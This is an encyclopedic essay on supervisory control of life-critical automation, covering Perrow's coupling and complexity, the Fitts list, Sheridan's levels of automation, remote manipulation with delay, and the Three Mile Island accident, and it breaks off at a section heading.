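# Tightly coupled systems and human supervision of life-critical automation, from control rooms to driverless cars

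## What tight coupling and supervisory control mean

In nuclear power stations, airliners, air-defence batteries and, more recently, cars, computers do much of the work from moment to moment while people watch and step in when something goes wrong. Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. It lets a few people run processes too fast or too intricate to run by hand, but those people have to take over, often at short notice, a process they were not running. This tends to happen when the process behaves in a way nobody foresaw. Whether they succeed depends on them, on the computer, and on how fast trouble in one part of the system spreads to the rest.

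All of these are sociotechnical systems, in which people, organisations, rules and machines together produce a result that none produces alone. A safe landing takes an aircraft and its crew, but also air traffic controllers, mechanics, an airline that schedules the crew's rest, and rules about how far apart aircraft must fly.

### Supervisory control

The term "supervisory control" comes from ordinary management. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council, compared the operator of an automated system with a boss who has staff. The boss gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and then summarize the results. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff. A person sets goals for the computer, watches it carry them out and intervenes from time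 to time, while the computer does the moment-to-moment control.

The report broke the supervisor's work into a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it and making small adjustments, intervening when automatic control is not enough, and learning from the experience to plan better. Monitoring and adjusting alternate at very short intervals, but what a supervisor learns may not affect planning until much later. In the report's simplest case, a lift operator sees a passenger about to step in and presses the "door open" button to keep the doors from closing automatically.

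Sheridan and Hennessy also separated a strict sense of supervisory control from a broad one. In the strict sense, the computer closes a control loop by acting on the world, measuring the result through its own sensors and correcting itself, with only a blanket authorisation from the supervisor. A room thermostat is a simple example. In the broad sense, the computer need only digest data for a display or turn a short command into detailed actions without immediate feedback. The two can look identical to the operator, who sees and acts through the computer either way.

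A simple way to distinguish supervisory control from similar arrangements is to ask what happens when the person does nothing. Under manual control, the work stops or goes wrong, as when a driver lets go of the wheel and soon leaves the road. Where a person has to approve each action, the machine proposes one and waits, so inattention only delays the work. Under supervisory control, the machine carries on whether or not the supervisor is paying attention. A fully automated machine also carries on, but nobody is responsible for stepping in, so the designers have to provide for every emergency in advance.

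The boundaries between these modes are not sharp. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, treated the modes of control as a continuum and reproduced a ten-level scale by Thomas Sheridan, the engineer who had chaired the workshop. At level five the computer acts only if the operator approves; at level six the operator has a limited time to veto; at level ten the computer ignores the operator. At level six a person can in principle stop every action, but the action goes ahead if she is slow, so in practice it works like supervisory control with a very short deadline. A single job can also mix the modes. A driver using cruise control supervises the car's speed and steers by hand.

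Some writers say that a supervisor is "on the loop" rather than in it. In Scientific American's *What NASA Could Teach Tesla about Autopilot's Limits*, Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who then ran a laboratory on humans and autonomy at Duke University, used the phrase for a person who interacts only intermittently with a remote automated system. Sheridan and Hennessy pointed out that the supervisor of a complex, semi-independent system cannot be aware of everything that happens in it, and may be unable to weigh all the relevant facts even with full access to them. They therefore wanted designers to show only the information needed for a decision, alert the supervisor to failures, and suggest courses of action or at least set out the likely results of each.

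### Interactive complexity and coupling

Some systems are much harder to supervise than others. The sociologist Charles Perrow sorted systems by two properties, interactive complexity and coupling, in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory from his 1984 book.

Interactive complexity is the potential for parts to affect each other in unplanned ways that are hidden or not immediately understood. For example, a kettle and a freezer might share a circuit breaker, a link that nobody intended and nobody standing in the kitchen could see. If a faulty kettle trips the breaker as the family leaves for a week, they come home to spoiled food. Perrow's industrial example is a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another. According to *Book Review Normal Accidents*, a summary of his book for a university course, a failed heat exchanger in such a plant upsets both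 stages at once, and the operators face two intermingled sets of symptoms. Designers choose the arrangement anyway because it saves fuel.

To judge whether a system is complex in this sense, Perrow looks for parts that sit close together, components that serve several subsystems, controls that interact, instruments that show a condition only indirectly, and processes that people understand only in part. A large number of parts is not enough to make a system complex: an assembly line has many, but a failure in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end. Perrow calls such systems linear.

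Coupling concerns the room between the parts. In a tightly coupled system there is so little slack that a change in one part quickly forces a change in others. Slack means spare time, space, staff or equipment that lets a system absorb a fault before harm follows. Perrow's marks are these:

| | Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Not possible | Possible |
| Order of the steps | Fixed | Changeable |
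| Routes to the goal | One | Several |
| Slack in supplies, equipment and staff | Little | Available |
| Buffers and backups | Only those that designers built in | Also those that happen to be at hand |
| Substitutes | Few, and planned in advance | Often found on the spot |

Cars driving nose to tail on a motorway show most of these at once. When the first one brakes, the second must brake immediately, then the third, in that order. If the neighbouring lanes are full, the drivers can only brake, and their only protection is what the manufacturers built into the cars. If the gaps were doubled, the same cars and drivers would form a much more loosely coupled system. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research, emphasises time. It considers a process tightly coupled if it must finish within a certain period once it has started. By that standard, the agency counts hospitals as tightly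 coupled, but not healthcare organisations in general.

The row on buffers is probably the most important one for a human supervisor. People can often rescue a loosely coupled system with whatever is at hand, but a tightly coupled one, as *Book Review Normal Accidents* explains, survives a failure only if its designers anticipated the failure and provided for it. The supervisor of a tightly coupled system is herself one of the built-in buffers, and she can improvise only with the controls in front of her.

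Tight coupling and interactive complexity can occur separately. A dam is tightly coupled but linear, so when a part fails, people can understand what is happening, though they may be unable to stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since another teacher can stand in for an absent one and a dean can delay or retract a mistaken decision. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argued in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that tight coupling itself leads to interactive complexity. That is plausible for systems with many cross-connections, where a fast disturbance reaches parts that nobody had thought about together, but the dam suggests that it does not hold everywhere.

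Coupling can also change. According to Perrow, air traffic control was more tightly coupled until separation rules and narrow routes became technically feasible. Dulac and colleagues describe the resulting system, in which controllers work in separate sectors, strict limits govern handovers between sectors, and the slack between aircraft gives controllers time to correct a mistake before it matters.

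Perrow classed nuclear power stations as both complex and tightly coupled. Their operators need time to work out what is going on, but the process may not allow it. An operator who acts on a wrong diagnosis can make things worse. Perrow concluded that some accidents in such systems are unavoidable, though other researchers dispute this.

### Coupling between people and organisations

Links of this kind also exist between organisations that share no machinery. Suppose a fault at an electricity utility blacks out part of a city. Lifts stop between floors, and the fire service sends crews to free the people inside. The traffic signals are out, so the crews travel slowly, and if a building catches fire in the meantime, fewer engines are available. The utility and the fire service depend on the same streets and serve the same residents, but the people in each control room see mainly their own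 organisation's part of the problem.

Perrow describes a longer and stranger chain of events. A large reinsurance company found that it earned more by moving premiums between currencies than by its older business of judging risks, so it hired more traders and cut its property inspectors. The remaining inspectors had no time to rate properties adequately, and the company encouraged them to sign up risky ones to collect the premiums. Losses rose, but the currency gains more than covered them, and the public suffered more fires and explosions. In effect, currency trading had come to influence the safety of industrial plants, and probably no supervisor in those plants could have foreseen it.

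Before 1 January 2000, many people feared that computers unable to handle the new date would fail and cause one another to fail. Cash machines, credit card systems, power plants and traffic lights did fail in places, but the failures stayed isolated. Perrow took this to mean that a single hard-wired system may be tightly coupled internally but only loosely coupled to its neighbours. He acknowledged that this was a favourable test, because organisations had repaired and tested their systems beforehand and everybody was watching for failures.

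### The time needed to intervene

A supervisor can prevent harm only if there is time to do so. The time between the fault and the harm must exceed the sum of everything that has to happen in between:

$$T_{\text{harm}} > t_{\text{cue}} + t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} + t_{\text{response}}$$

Here $T_{\text{harm}}$ is the time from the fault to the harm if nobody acts, $t_{\text{cue}}$ is the delay until the first sign of trouble appears, and $t_{\text{response}}$ is the time the system needs to respond to the person's action. The four terms in the middle are the times the person takes.

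Different industries measure the time available to an operator between different points. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007), which deals with fires at US nuclear plants, measures it from the cue to the adverse consequences. It compares this available time with the time needed for diagnosis, including the decision to act, and for implementation, which covers fetching equipment, walking to the right place, doing the work and checking that it had the desired effect. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* starts at the initiating event instead, so a late cue reduces the part of the available time left for the operator to respond. EEMUA's *Operator Response Time*, a glossary entry from an association of industrial equipment users, uses an earlier end point, when action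 is required to prevent the consequences.

In a car, that difference in end points can decide the outcome. In an illustrative case, a car is travelling at 100 km/h, or about 28 metres a second, when a stationary lorry comes into view 120 metres ahead. The driver takes three seconds to notice the hazard, understand it, decide and press the brake, which then takes 7 metres per second off the car's speed every second. The car travels about 83 metres before it begins to slow.

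A driver who takes three seconds to respond hits the lorry at about 58 km/h. The car would take 4.3 seconds to reach the lorry at its original speed, but after the driver responds it needs another 55 metres to stop, for a total of 138. To avoid the collision, the driver had to brake within 2.3 seconds of the lorry appearing. A driver who responded within one second would have stopped with 37 metres to spare. Stephen Casner, a NASA research psychologist, told Scientific American that a driver has one second when something pops up in front of the car, while a pilot usually has several minutes. His one-second figure is a rule of thumb, but the difference between the two jobs is real.

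A slow chemical process gives operators far more time to respond. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a tank is filling too fast and the high-level alarm sounds 40 minutes before it would overflow. The operator needs 2 minutes to notice, 10 to find the stuck valve, 3 to decide what to do and 10 to walk out and close another valve by hand. The flow stops a minute later. The whole response takes 26 minutes, which leaves 14 to call a colleague or correct a mistake. The operator has this margin because someone set the alarm low enough. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives the design principle that alarm levels should leave operators enough time for their defined response before the plant's condition escalates.

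However, a long interval does not guarantee a good response. HSE notes that staff at the Milford Haven refinery faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the incident there. When alarms arrive faster than people can sort them, the time needed to notice and understand the one that matters can exceed almost any margin. The response also depends on equipment. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* describes a chain of sensor, alarm, operator response and output equipment, and a quick operator cannot help if the sensor has failed.

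A driverless car that has stopped to wait for a remote adviser is the opposite case to the car at speed, but how safely it can wait depends on what else needs the space. In a parking bay, nothing gets worse while it waits, and the adviser can think for two minutes with little more than inconvenience to the passengers. On a level crossing or across the doors of a fire station, the car has to move before the next train or emergency call, and the adviser may not know when that will come.

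People must also meet the condition reliably. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission distinguishes a feasible action, which people can complete within the available time, from a reliable one, which different crews can repeat under varying conditions with a high rate of success. An operator who succeeds in one attempt out of three has shown only that the action is feasible. Reliability therefore depends more on the slow responses than on the average one, and a supervisor can be slow because she is busy elsewhere. Sheridan and Hennessy emphasised that one supervisor may serve many automated subsystems. This works as long as they need help one at a time, but in a common-cause failure, a single event disables several parts at once and the requests arrive together. If ten stopped cars each need two minutes from the same adviser, the last one waits 18 minutes before anybody looks at it.

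## Dividing work between people and machines, 1951 to 1978

In 1950, aircraft arriving at a crowded American airport circled in a stack until controllers could bring them down, usually one aircraft and one layer at a time. Delays occasionally reached several hours. The Air Navigation Development Board, a government body planning a better system, paid for a study by ten psychologists under Paul Fitts of Ohio State University.

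Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, described four systems that the board might build. In the first, machines would run everything without controllers. In the second, machines would run everything while people monitored them and took over in an emergency. In the third, machines would do most of the work but leave certain critical functions to people. In the fourth, people would stay in charge, with better displays, radio links and computers to help them. Engineers later called the second arrangement supervisory control, and the psychologists had serious doubts about it.

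### The Fitts list

To help the board choose, the group compared people with the machines of the day. Engineers now call the comparison the Fitts list:

| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
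| Storing a great deal for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Some entries were based on measurements. In one set of flight tests, experimenters blindfolded and disoriented pilots, then uncovered their eyes and asked them to level the aircraft. An autopilot would have responded much faster than the pilots, who took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin moving the controls when they had only the instruments and 1.35 seconds when they could see the ground.

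Fitts and colleagues admitted that other claims were closer to informed opinion. They suspected that people cope better than machines with overload, because automatic telephone exchanges had broken down completely in disasters where human switchboard operators might have connected at least some calls. They wanted research on this before anyone relied on it. They also limited the comparison to the machines of their time, since they could not foresee what engineers would build. Machines have since become good at several things in the left-hand column, including recognising patterns.

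The list leaves out monitoring, although much of the group's advice concerned it. People who have little to do for long periods become bored and inattentive, and sometimes fall asleep. Even if an alarm got the monitor's attention in time, he could not make sensible decisions without knowing what the traffic had been doing just before the failure. The group recommended instead that people direct the traffic and machines check them. Equipment could, for instance, prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Railways already worked this way, with people keeping the trains moving and mainly automatic machinery guarding against collisions.

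The psychologists also expected automation to weaken people's skills. A pilot who routinely used automatic landing equipment might lose the ability to land by hand, and would then need special training for emergencies. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that submitted the report, predicted in his foreword that some readers would dispute its claim that people make poor monitors. He thought experiments could settle the question.

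### Why a list was not enough

Sixty years after the Fitts list appeared, de Winter and Dodou (2011) wrote in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* that designers still used it more than any other method, although researchers had attacked it for decades. Taken literally, the list means that designers should automate every function a machine performs better and leave the rest to a person.

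Critics pointed out that the list has no place for a function that both people and machines can do well, or that neither can. It also assumes that a designer assigns each function permanently, whereas a person and a computer may pass a task back and forth as the workload changes. It leaves out fatigue, time pressure and the organisation around the job.

A more serious objection is that automating one function changes the others. The researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods, whom de Winter and Dodou quote, rejected the idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses. In Dekker's view, using a computer's strength creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often unexpected ones. If a computer takes over spotting aircraft on converging courses, the controller still exercises judgement, as the list recommends. But she used to learn where all the aircraft were by searching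 for conflicts herself, so she now has less to base her judgement on.

De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a scientific theory, whose purpose is to explain the decisions designers have already made. It captures the main regularity, that machines take over a function once they do it better. Rival methods allow for more factors, but they tend to apply to narrow cases, and researchers have tried many of them only in laboratories. This defends the list reasonably well as history, but it is less help to someone designing a control room who has to decide what the person in it should do.

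### Working through a delay

In the early 1960s, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) approached the division of work differently, by studying remote manipulators, mechanical arms that let an operator handle things at a distance. In a master-slave manipulator, the operator moves one arm, the master, and a second arm, the slave, copies the movement. The manipulators of the time worked over short distances, often through direct linkages, so the slave arm copied the movement almost immediately. Spaceflight raised the prospect of operating an arm on the Moon from Earth.

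The Moon is about 384,000 km away, so a radio command takes about 1.3 seconds to get there, and the picture takes as long to come back. Suppose a robot arm on the Moon moves at 10 cm a second, and the operator releases the control the instant she sees its hand reach a rock. The hand has already moved past the rock for 1.3 seconds, and it keeps moving for another 1.3 seconds until her command arrives, so it overshoots by 26 cm. If she steers back in the same way, she overshoots again.

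In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, Sheridan and Ferrell (1963) measured how delay affected the time people needed for a simple task. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, put a delay between master and slave for both simple and complex tasks. Without being told to, most of his operators made a move, then waited to see the result before making the next one.

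Moving and waiting avoids the overshoot, but the waits add up. In simplified form, the time for a task is

$$T \approx T_0 + N\tau$$

where $T_0$ is the time without delay, $N$ is the number of waits and $\tau$ is the round-trip delay. A job that takes 20 seconds without delay, and in which the operator has to stop and look 12 times, takes about 51 seconds from the Earth to the Moon. Ferrell could predict the times accurately from data that he had collected without any delay, because they depended on how far an operator moved before she needed to look again. Sweeping the arm across open ground takes few looks. Fitting a bolt into a hole takes many.

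However, waiting does not help with anything that happens between looks. In the Moon's weak gravity, a rock that slips from the gripper half a metre up lands after about 0.8 seconds. The operator on Earth does not see it slip until half a second after it has landed. In the inequality for intervention, $t_{\text{cue}}$ and $t_{\text{response}}$ alone add up to more than $T_{\text{harm}}$, so even an operator who reacted instantly would be too late.

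Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) therefore proposed putting a computer beside the arm to make limited decisions under the supervision of a person on Earth. The computer could, for instance, tighten the grip as soon as a touch sensor detected a slip, because the signals would travel only a few metres by wire. The operator would send a goal, such as picking up the rock and putting it in a tray, and would wait out the delay once per instruction instead of at every movement. If two instructions replaced the 12 looks in the example, the delay would add about 5 seconds to the job, compared with 31.

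The US Air Force funded an early test of supervisory control. In *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, McCandlish (1967) had operators call up a series of automatic programs at a simulated remote site. This method had some advantages when the task was hard to control directly. Intermittent pictures did not seem to hurt the operators' performance, so a link that carried little information might be good enough.

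### The undersea study

This work had a more immediate use at sea. Bosse and Heckman (1980) explained in *Development of an Underwater Manipulator for Use on a Free-Swimming Unmanned Submersible* that companies had laid about 7,000 miles of pipeline in US waters, all of which needed inspection, but the most advanced diving technology could take a diver down only 1,000 feet. Uncrewed submersibles could go deeper, but the cable connecting them to a ship slowed them down and could tangle. Without a cable, they had to communicate by sound, which carried far less data.

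Bosse and Heckman of the US Navy described a scheme with two computers. The operator worked continuously with a computer at her station. A second computer, on the submersible, ran the motors and sensors without interruption and exchanged short messages with the first.

The Office of Naval Research sponsored Sheridan's laboratory at MIT to develop the principles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how operators could search the seabed, recover objects and manipulate them with different degrees of automation. A search can follow a programmed track for a long time, but recovering an object of unknown shape may require new instructions at every stage, so not all of the tasks could realistically be fully automated.

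A better display could sometimes compensate for a poor link without making the vehicle more independent. In *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*, Verplank proposed adding a predictor, a computed estimate of the vehicle's movement, to the slow video or sonar picture. In simulations, operators with this display steered well by hand in conditions that otherwise made control practically impossible.

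Under supervisory control, the operator has a different set of jobs, which the diagram by Bosse and Heckman lists as planning, teaching, monitoring and intervening. Teaching means giving the computer a series of commands or guiding the arm through a movement for it to record. The operator also decides whether to trade control with the computer, so that one of them does the whole task for a while, or to share it, so that both work on it at once. Learning from experience, the last step in the cycle that Sheridan and Hennessy published in 1984, was probably added later, since it does not appear in the 1980 diagram.

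Unscrewing a nut shows how these jobs fit together. With an MIT system called SUPERMAN, the operator moved the mechanical hand to the nut, lined it up and gave a signal. The computer turned the nut half a turn, pulled back to test whether it was off, and repeated these steps until it was. Once somebody had taught the computer this routine, the operator could use it on a nut elsewhere by showing the computer where to start.

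Brooks and Sheridan, in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, compared supervisory control with four kinds of manual control in six tasks. Supervisory control gave better results than switches, a joystick, or a master-slave arm without force feedback. People using a master-slave arm with force feedback, which let them feel the forces on the slave, were slightly faster than under supervisory control but made more errors. Four of the tasks had three subjects and the other two had only one, so the exact differences do not mean much. Brooks and Sheridan also ran all the tests with no time delay in the link. They expected supervisory control to have a larger advantage when the link was poor, which is plausible, but they had not yet tested this.

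### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank also set out the original version of the ten-level scale that Hawley and colleagues reproduced. The table applies it to an invented case in which an undersea pipeline is leaking and a submersible with an arm is waiting beside several valves.

| Level | What happens at the leaking pipeline |
|---|---|
| 1 | The operator chooses a valve and works out how to close it; the computer only carries out her instructions. |
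| 2 | The computer lists the valves that might stop the leak. |
| 3 | The computer lists them and suggests one, which the operator need not follow. |
| 4 | The computer selects a valve; the operator closes it or does not. |
| 5 | The computer selects a valve and closes it if the operator approves. |
| 6 | The computer selects a valve, tells the operator and closes it unless she stops it in time. |
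| 7 | The computer closes a valve and always tells her afterwards. |
| 8 | The computer closes a valve and tells her only if she asks. |
| 9 | The computer closes a valve and decides whether to tell her. |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to close a valve at all, and whether to tell her. |

If the operator has not answered, the valve stays open at level five and closes at level six.

When there is plenty of time, this matters only if she is inattentive. Suppose she needs 20 seconds to study the picture, decide whether the computer has chosen the right valve and get her answer to the submersible, and the valve takes 10 seconds to close. If the leak does no serious harm for five minutes, the designers can give her a minute to object, and she can do her job properly at either level.

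Now suppose that serious harm begins 25 seconds after the computer displays its choice. At level five, she approves the choice after 20 seconds and the valve is shut after 30, which is 5 seconds too late. At level six, the computer has to start closing the valve within 15 seconds, before she has finished checking. This prevents the harm if the computer chose the right valve, but if it chose the wrong one, she had no real chance to stop it, and the system in effect worked at level seven.

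A veto gives the operator real control only if the time allowed for it, $W$, satisfies

$$t_{\text{check}} < W < T_{\text{harm}} - t_{\text{response}}$$

where $t_{\text{check}}$ is the time she needs to assess the choice and deliver an answer, and $T_{\text{harm}}$ runs from the moment the computer displays its choice. In the example $W$ would have to be more than 20 seconds and less than 15. No design of the veto can fix that. The designers would have to slow the leak, speed up the valve or the check, or accept that either the approval comes too late or the computer acts without one.

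At the original sixth level, the computer was to inform the person in plenty of time to stop it. The later version no longer required plenty of time. The scale also uses a single number for a whole system, even though a computer may, for example, gather data by itself but need approval to act. Researchers later rated four stages separately, from acquiring information to carrying out the action.

### One slow vehicle and an attentive expert

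The undersea work concerned vehicles that could usually wait safely. The Navy's test submersible was measured at 1.8 knots, slower than a person walks. Its builders had made it slightly buoyant so that it would drift towards the surface with its motors off. In Bosse and Heckman's scheme, the vehicle's computer was supposed to detect when it should stop for help, which assumes that stopping is safe and that somebody is free to help. There was one operator for one vehicle, so no other vehicle would be waiting for her attention.

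The operators in the MIT experiments also knew the equipment and had reasons to concentrate. Brooks and Sheridan gave their trained subjects an average of about 20 hours of practice and offered bonuses for the best combination of speed and accuracy. Brooks was the most experienced subject, with over 200 hours of practice. The subjects started the computer on a short job and waited for it to finish, and they did not have to watch for hours for a fault that might never come. Fitts and colleagues had doubted that people could do that kind of monitoring well, and had suggested studying the people who monitored power plants to find out.

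## Three Mile Island and the dispute over unavoidable accidents, from 1979

In the early hours of 28 March 1979, a shift supervisor, a foreman and two control-room operators were in charge of Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Their job was to watch a largely automatic plant and take over if something failed, which Fitts and colleagues thought people do badly. Part of the reactor core melted that day. The *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes it as the most serious accident in the history of US commercial nuclear power, although the small releases of radioactivity had no detectable effects on health. Pumps that could have protected the core started automatically about two minutes into the accident, but the operators reduced their flow because they believed the reactor had too much water.

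### The first hours

A reactor of this type heats water in a closed circuit, under enough pressure to keep it liquid. In the steam generators, the hot water boils a separate supply of water, and the steam drives the turbine. A tank on the reactor circuit, the pressurizer, holds water with steam above it, and operators control the pressure of the whole circuit by heating or cooling the steam. The reactor vessel is normally full, so the plant had no gauge for the water level there. The operators judged the amount of water in the reactor from the level in the pressurizer.

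At 36 seconds past four, the pumps feeding the steam generators stopped, probably because water had leaked into an air system that controlled a water purifier's valves. The turbine shut down within two seconds. The water in the reactor circuit grew hotter and expanded, and a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened to let off pressure. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. Radioactive material in the fuel kept producing heat at about 6 per cent of the earlier rate, so the core still needed cooling.

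The relief valve should have closed after 13 seconds, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel indicated only that the electric power used to open the valve was off, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had shut.

A second fault took up some of their attention. Three emergency pumps had started, and an operator saw that they were running, but he did not see that closed valves on the two pipes to the steam generators were blocking the water. Two lights showed that the valves were closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why he missed the other. Eight minutes passed before Craig Faust, one of the operators, opened the valves. The delay made no significant difference to the outcome, but it added to the confusion, as did about a hundred alarms within the first few minutes. Faust later told investigators that he "would have liked to have thrown away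 the alarm panel."

Meanwhile, the pressure in the reactor circuit was falling while the level in the pressurizer rose. The crew had never seen this combination, either in the plant or on a training simulator. The low pressure then automatically started two large pumps, which injected about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute, and the level rose further. Instructors had taught the operators to keep the pressurizer from filling completely, because without the steam cushion the pressure would be harder to control and the system might be damaged. Edward Frederick, the other operator, concluded that the pumps were injecting too much water. About two and a half minutes after they started, he switched one off and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

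The water level in the pressurizer was rising for other reasons. At first, more water was entering the circuit than leaving through the open valve. The steam generators then boiled dry, and the reactor water heated up and expanded. About five and a half minutes into the accident, water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed more water into the pressurizer. The gauge therefore climbed while the reactor was losing water. The operators took the high reading as confirmation that the circuit was too full and drained off still more.

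Over the next hour, they explained away or overlooked several other signs of a leak:

| Sign | What the crew made of it |
|---|---|
| The pipe below the relief valve reached 285°F (141°C); one emergency procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve. | Slight leaks had often kept the pipe near 200°F before the accident, and the supervisor put the rest down to heat left from the valve's opening. |
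| An alarm at 4:11 signalled water at the bottom of the reactor building, which later reached a depth of more than six feet in the sump. | Frederick did not know where the water came from and recommended stopping the pumps that removed it, in case it was radioactive. |
| Instruments at 4:20 showed more neutrons than normal, because steam had displaced water in the core. | Nobody recognised what this meant. |
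| Shortly after 5:00, the four main coolant pumps shook violently, because they were pumping steam as well as water. | The operators feared damage and had turned off all four by 5:41. |

Turning off the coolant pumps ended the forced flow of water through the core. At 6:22, the crew closed a backup valve and stopped the leak, but nobody restored full injection for almost another hour. By 6:48, as much as two-thirds of the 12-foot core may have been out of the water.

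Accounts differ on who thought of closing the backup valve. An engineer from the reactor's manufacturer, joining a conference call shortly after six, asked whether it was shut. Frederick credited a supervisor arriving for the next shift, but he also testified that the crew closed the valve because they could think of nothing else to do. If either of the first two accounts is right, the idea came from somebody who had not spent two hours with the original diagnosis. According to the course review of *Normal Accidents*, Perrow's 1984 book, people make a tentative guess about what is wrong, find that the first few results fit it, and forget that it was a guess. Later evidence against the guess then puzzles them, when it should make them doubt it.

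### Perrow's argument

Perrow developed his theory after Three Mile Island. It starts from the premise that in a system with enough parts, more than one is likely to be faulty at any time. Suppose a plant has 10,000 parts, each independently out of order for one hour in every 10,000. On average, one part is out of order at any moment, and about a quarter of the time at least two are. The plant has about 50 million possible pairs of faulty parts, far more than anyone could test.

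Most of these pairs are harmless. But in a system with high interactive complexity, some will combine in ways that confuse the operators for a while, and tight coupling lets the trouble spread in the meantime. Perrow called the result a system accident.

Three Mile Island fits the part about complexity well, but the part about coupling less neatly. Forced flow through the core continued until 5:41, about 100 minutes after the relief valve stuck, and for most of that time the crew could probably have prevented serious damage by closing one valve or leaving the injection pumps on. In the inequality for intervention, $t_{\text{act}}$ was very short and $T_{\text{harm}}$ was long compared with what a driver or pilot has, but $t_{\text{understand}}$ was more than two hours. Perrow's defenders could answer that the coupling was tight where it mattered, since the steam and the rising gauge had misled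 the crew within six minutes. Even so, a longer deadline alone would not necessarily have saved the reactor.

The next premise is that engineers cannot remove the danger by adding backups. A backup is another part, with its own connections, and people who trust it may take greater risks. It may also fail together with the part it backs up. If each of two pumps fails with probability $p$, and a fraction $\beta$ of those failures comes from a cause that disables both, then the chance of losing both is roughly

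$$P_{\text{both}} \approx \beta p + (1-\beta)^2 p^2$$

Suppose a plant has two pumps, and each fails once in 100 attempts. If their failures have entirely separate causes, both fail together once in 10,000 attempts. If a tenth of the failures have a common cause, both fail together about 11 times in 10,000, nearly always because of the common cause. The emergency water supply at Three Mile Island is an example of a common-cause failure. NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), issued eight days after the accident, listed six human, design and mechanical failures. The first was that both supply lines were shut off when the plant needed them. Staff had closed the valves on both lines for a routine test two days before the accident and may never have reopened them.

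Safety devices can also cause accidents directly. Dulac and colleagues describe a 1966 accident at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. A piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

Perrow concluded that system accidents are inevitable in systems with both properties. He called them "normal" in that sense, not because they are frequent, and he compared them to death, which is normal although each person dies only once. He argued that society should not build such systems if an accident would have extremely serious consequences.

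### Central orders or local judgement

Perrow thought better management would not solve the problem, because the two properties make opposite demands on an organisation. When parts interact in unexpected ways, nobody at headquarters can write the right instruction in advance, so the people on the spot need the freedom to investigate and act. When parts are tightly coupled, an action in one place quickly changes the problem elsewhere, so somebody at the centre has to coordinate the responses, and staff need to carry out prescribed steps at once, without debate. An organisation that trains people to obey promptly will find it hard to get the same people to question their orders.

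The crew at Three Mile Island had problems with both prescription and discretion. The designers had built automatic injection into the plant as a prescribed response, and Frederick used his discretion to override it. But he did so because of another prescription, the rule against filling the pressurizer. Requiring the crew to follow procedures more strictly would not have settled which instruction applied. That depended on whether the reactor was losing water, which the crew had misjudged.

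### Organisations that seldom fail

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues studied what they called high-reliability organisations, which did dangerous work and apparently had very few accidents. They looked at two US aircraft carriers, American air traffic control, electricity grid management and firefighting teams. According to the summary of this research in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009), these organisations had expert staff, stable technical processes and a great deal of redundancy. They gave safety a high priority, looked for problems and learned from them. The researchers thought that front-line staff sometimes had to improvise, or get round foolish rules, to keep the work safe in a crisis.

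One of their claims bears directly on Perrow's dilemma. Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist, argued that a strong shared culture allows an organisation to be centralised and decentralised at the same time. If every member of a deck crew has learned the same priorities and signs of danger, each can act without waiting for an order, and the others can predict roughly what he will do. This seems right for work that a crew practises every day, but a shared culture would have helped less at Three Mile Island, where the crew shared assumptions that were wrong.

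Dulac and colleagues object first to how the researchers chose their cases. Roberts proposed counting the times an organisation could have failed catastrophically but did not, and calling it highly reliable if the count is in the tens of thousands. Almost any organisation can pass this test. A chemical plant that could explode in any minute of the year has more than 525,000 opportunities to do so, so it could explode once a year and still pass. Accidents per landing or per hour of operation would be a fairer comparison, and by that measure landing on an aircraft carrier is rather dangerous.

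They also doubt that the organisations faced the conditions Perrow had described. La Porte and Paula Consolini wrote that staff had nearly full knowledge of the technical side of their operations, whereas interactive complexity means that nobody can fully anticipate how the parts will interact. The researchers had observed the carriers in peacetime, when a captain could delay flights in bad weather or divert aircraft. With that much slack, the carriers' record is not much evidence against Perrow.

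The word "reliability" is also misleading, because a person can do exactly what the organisation trained him to do every time and still produce a dangerous result. The operators at Three Mile Island were reliable in this sense when they kept the pressurizer from filling.

### What the accident record can settle

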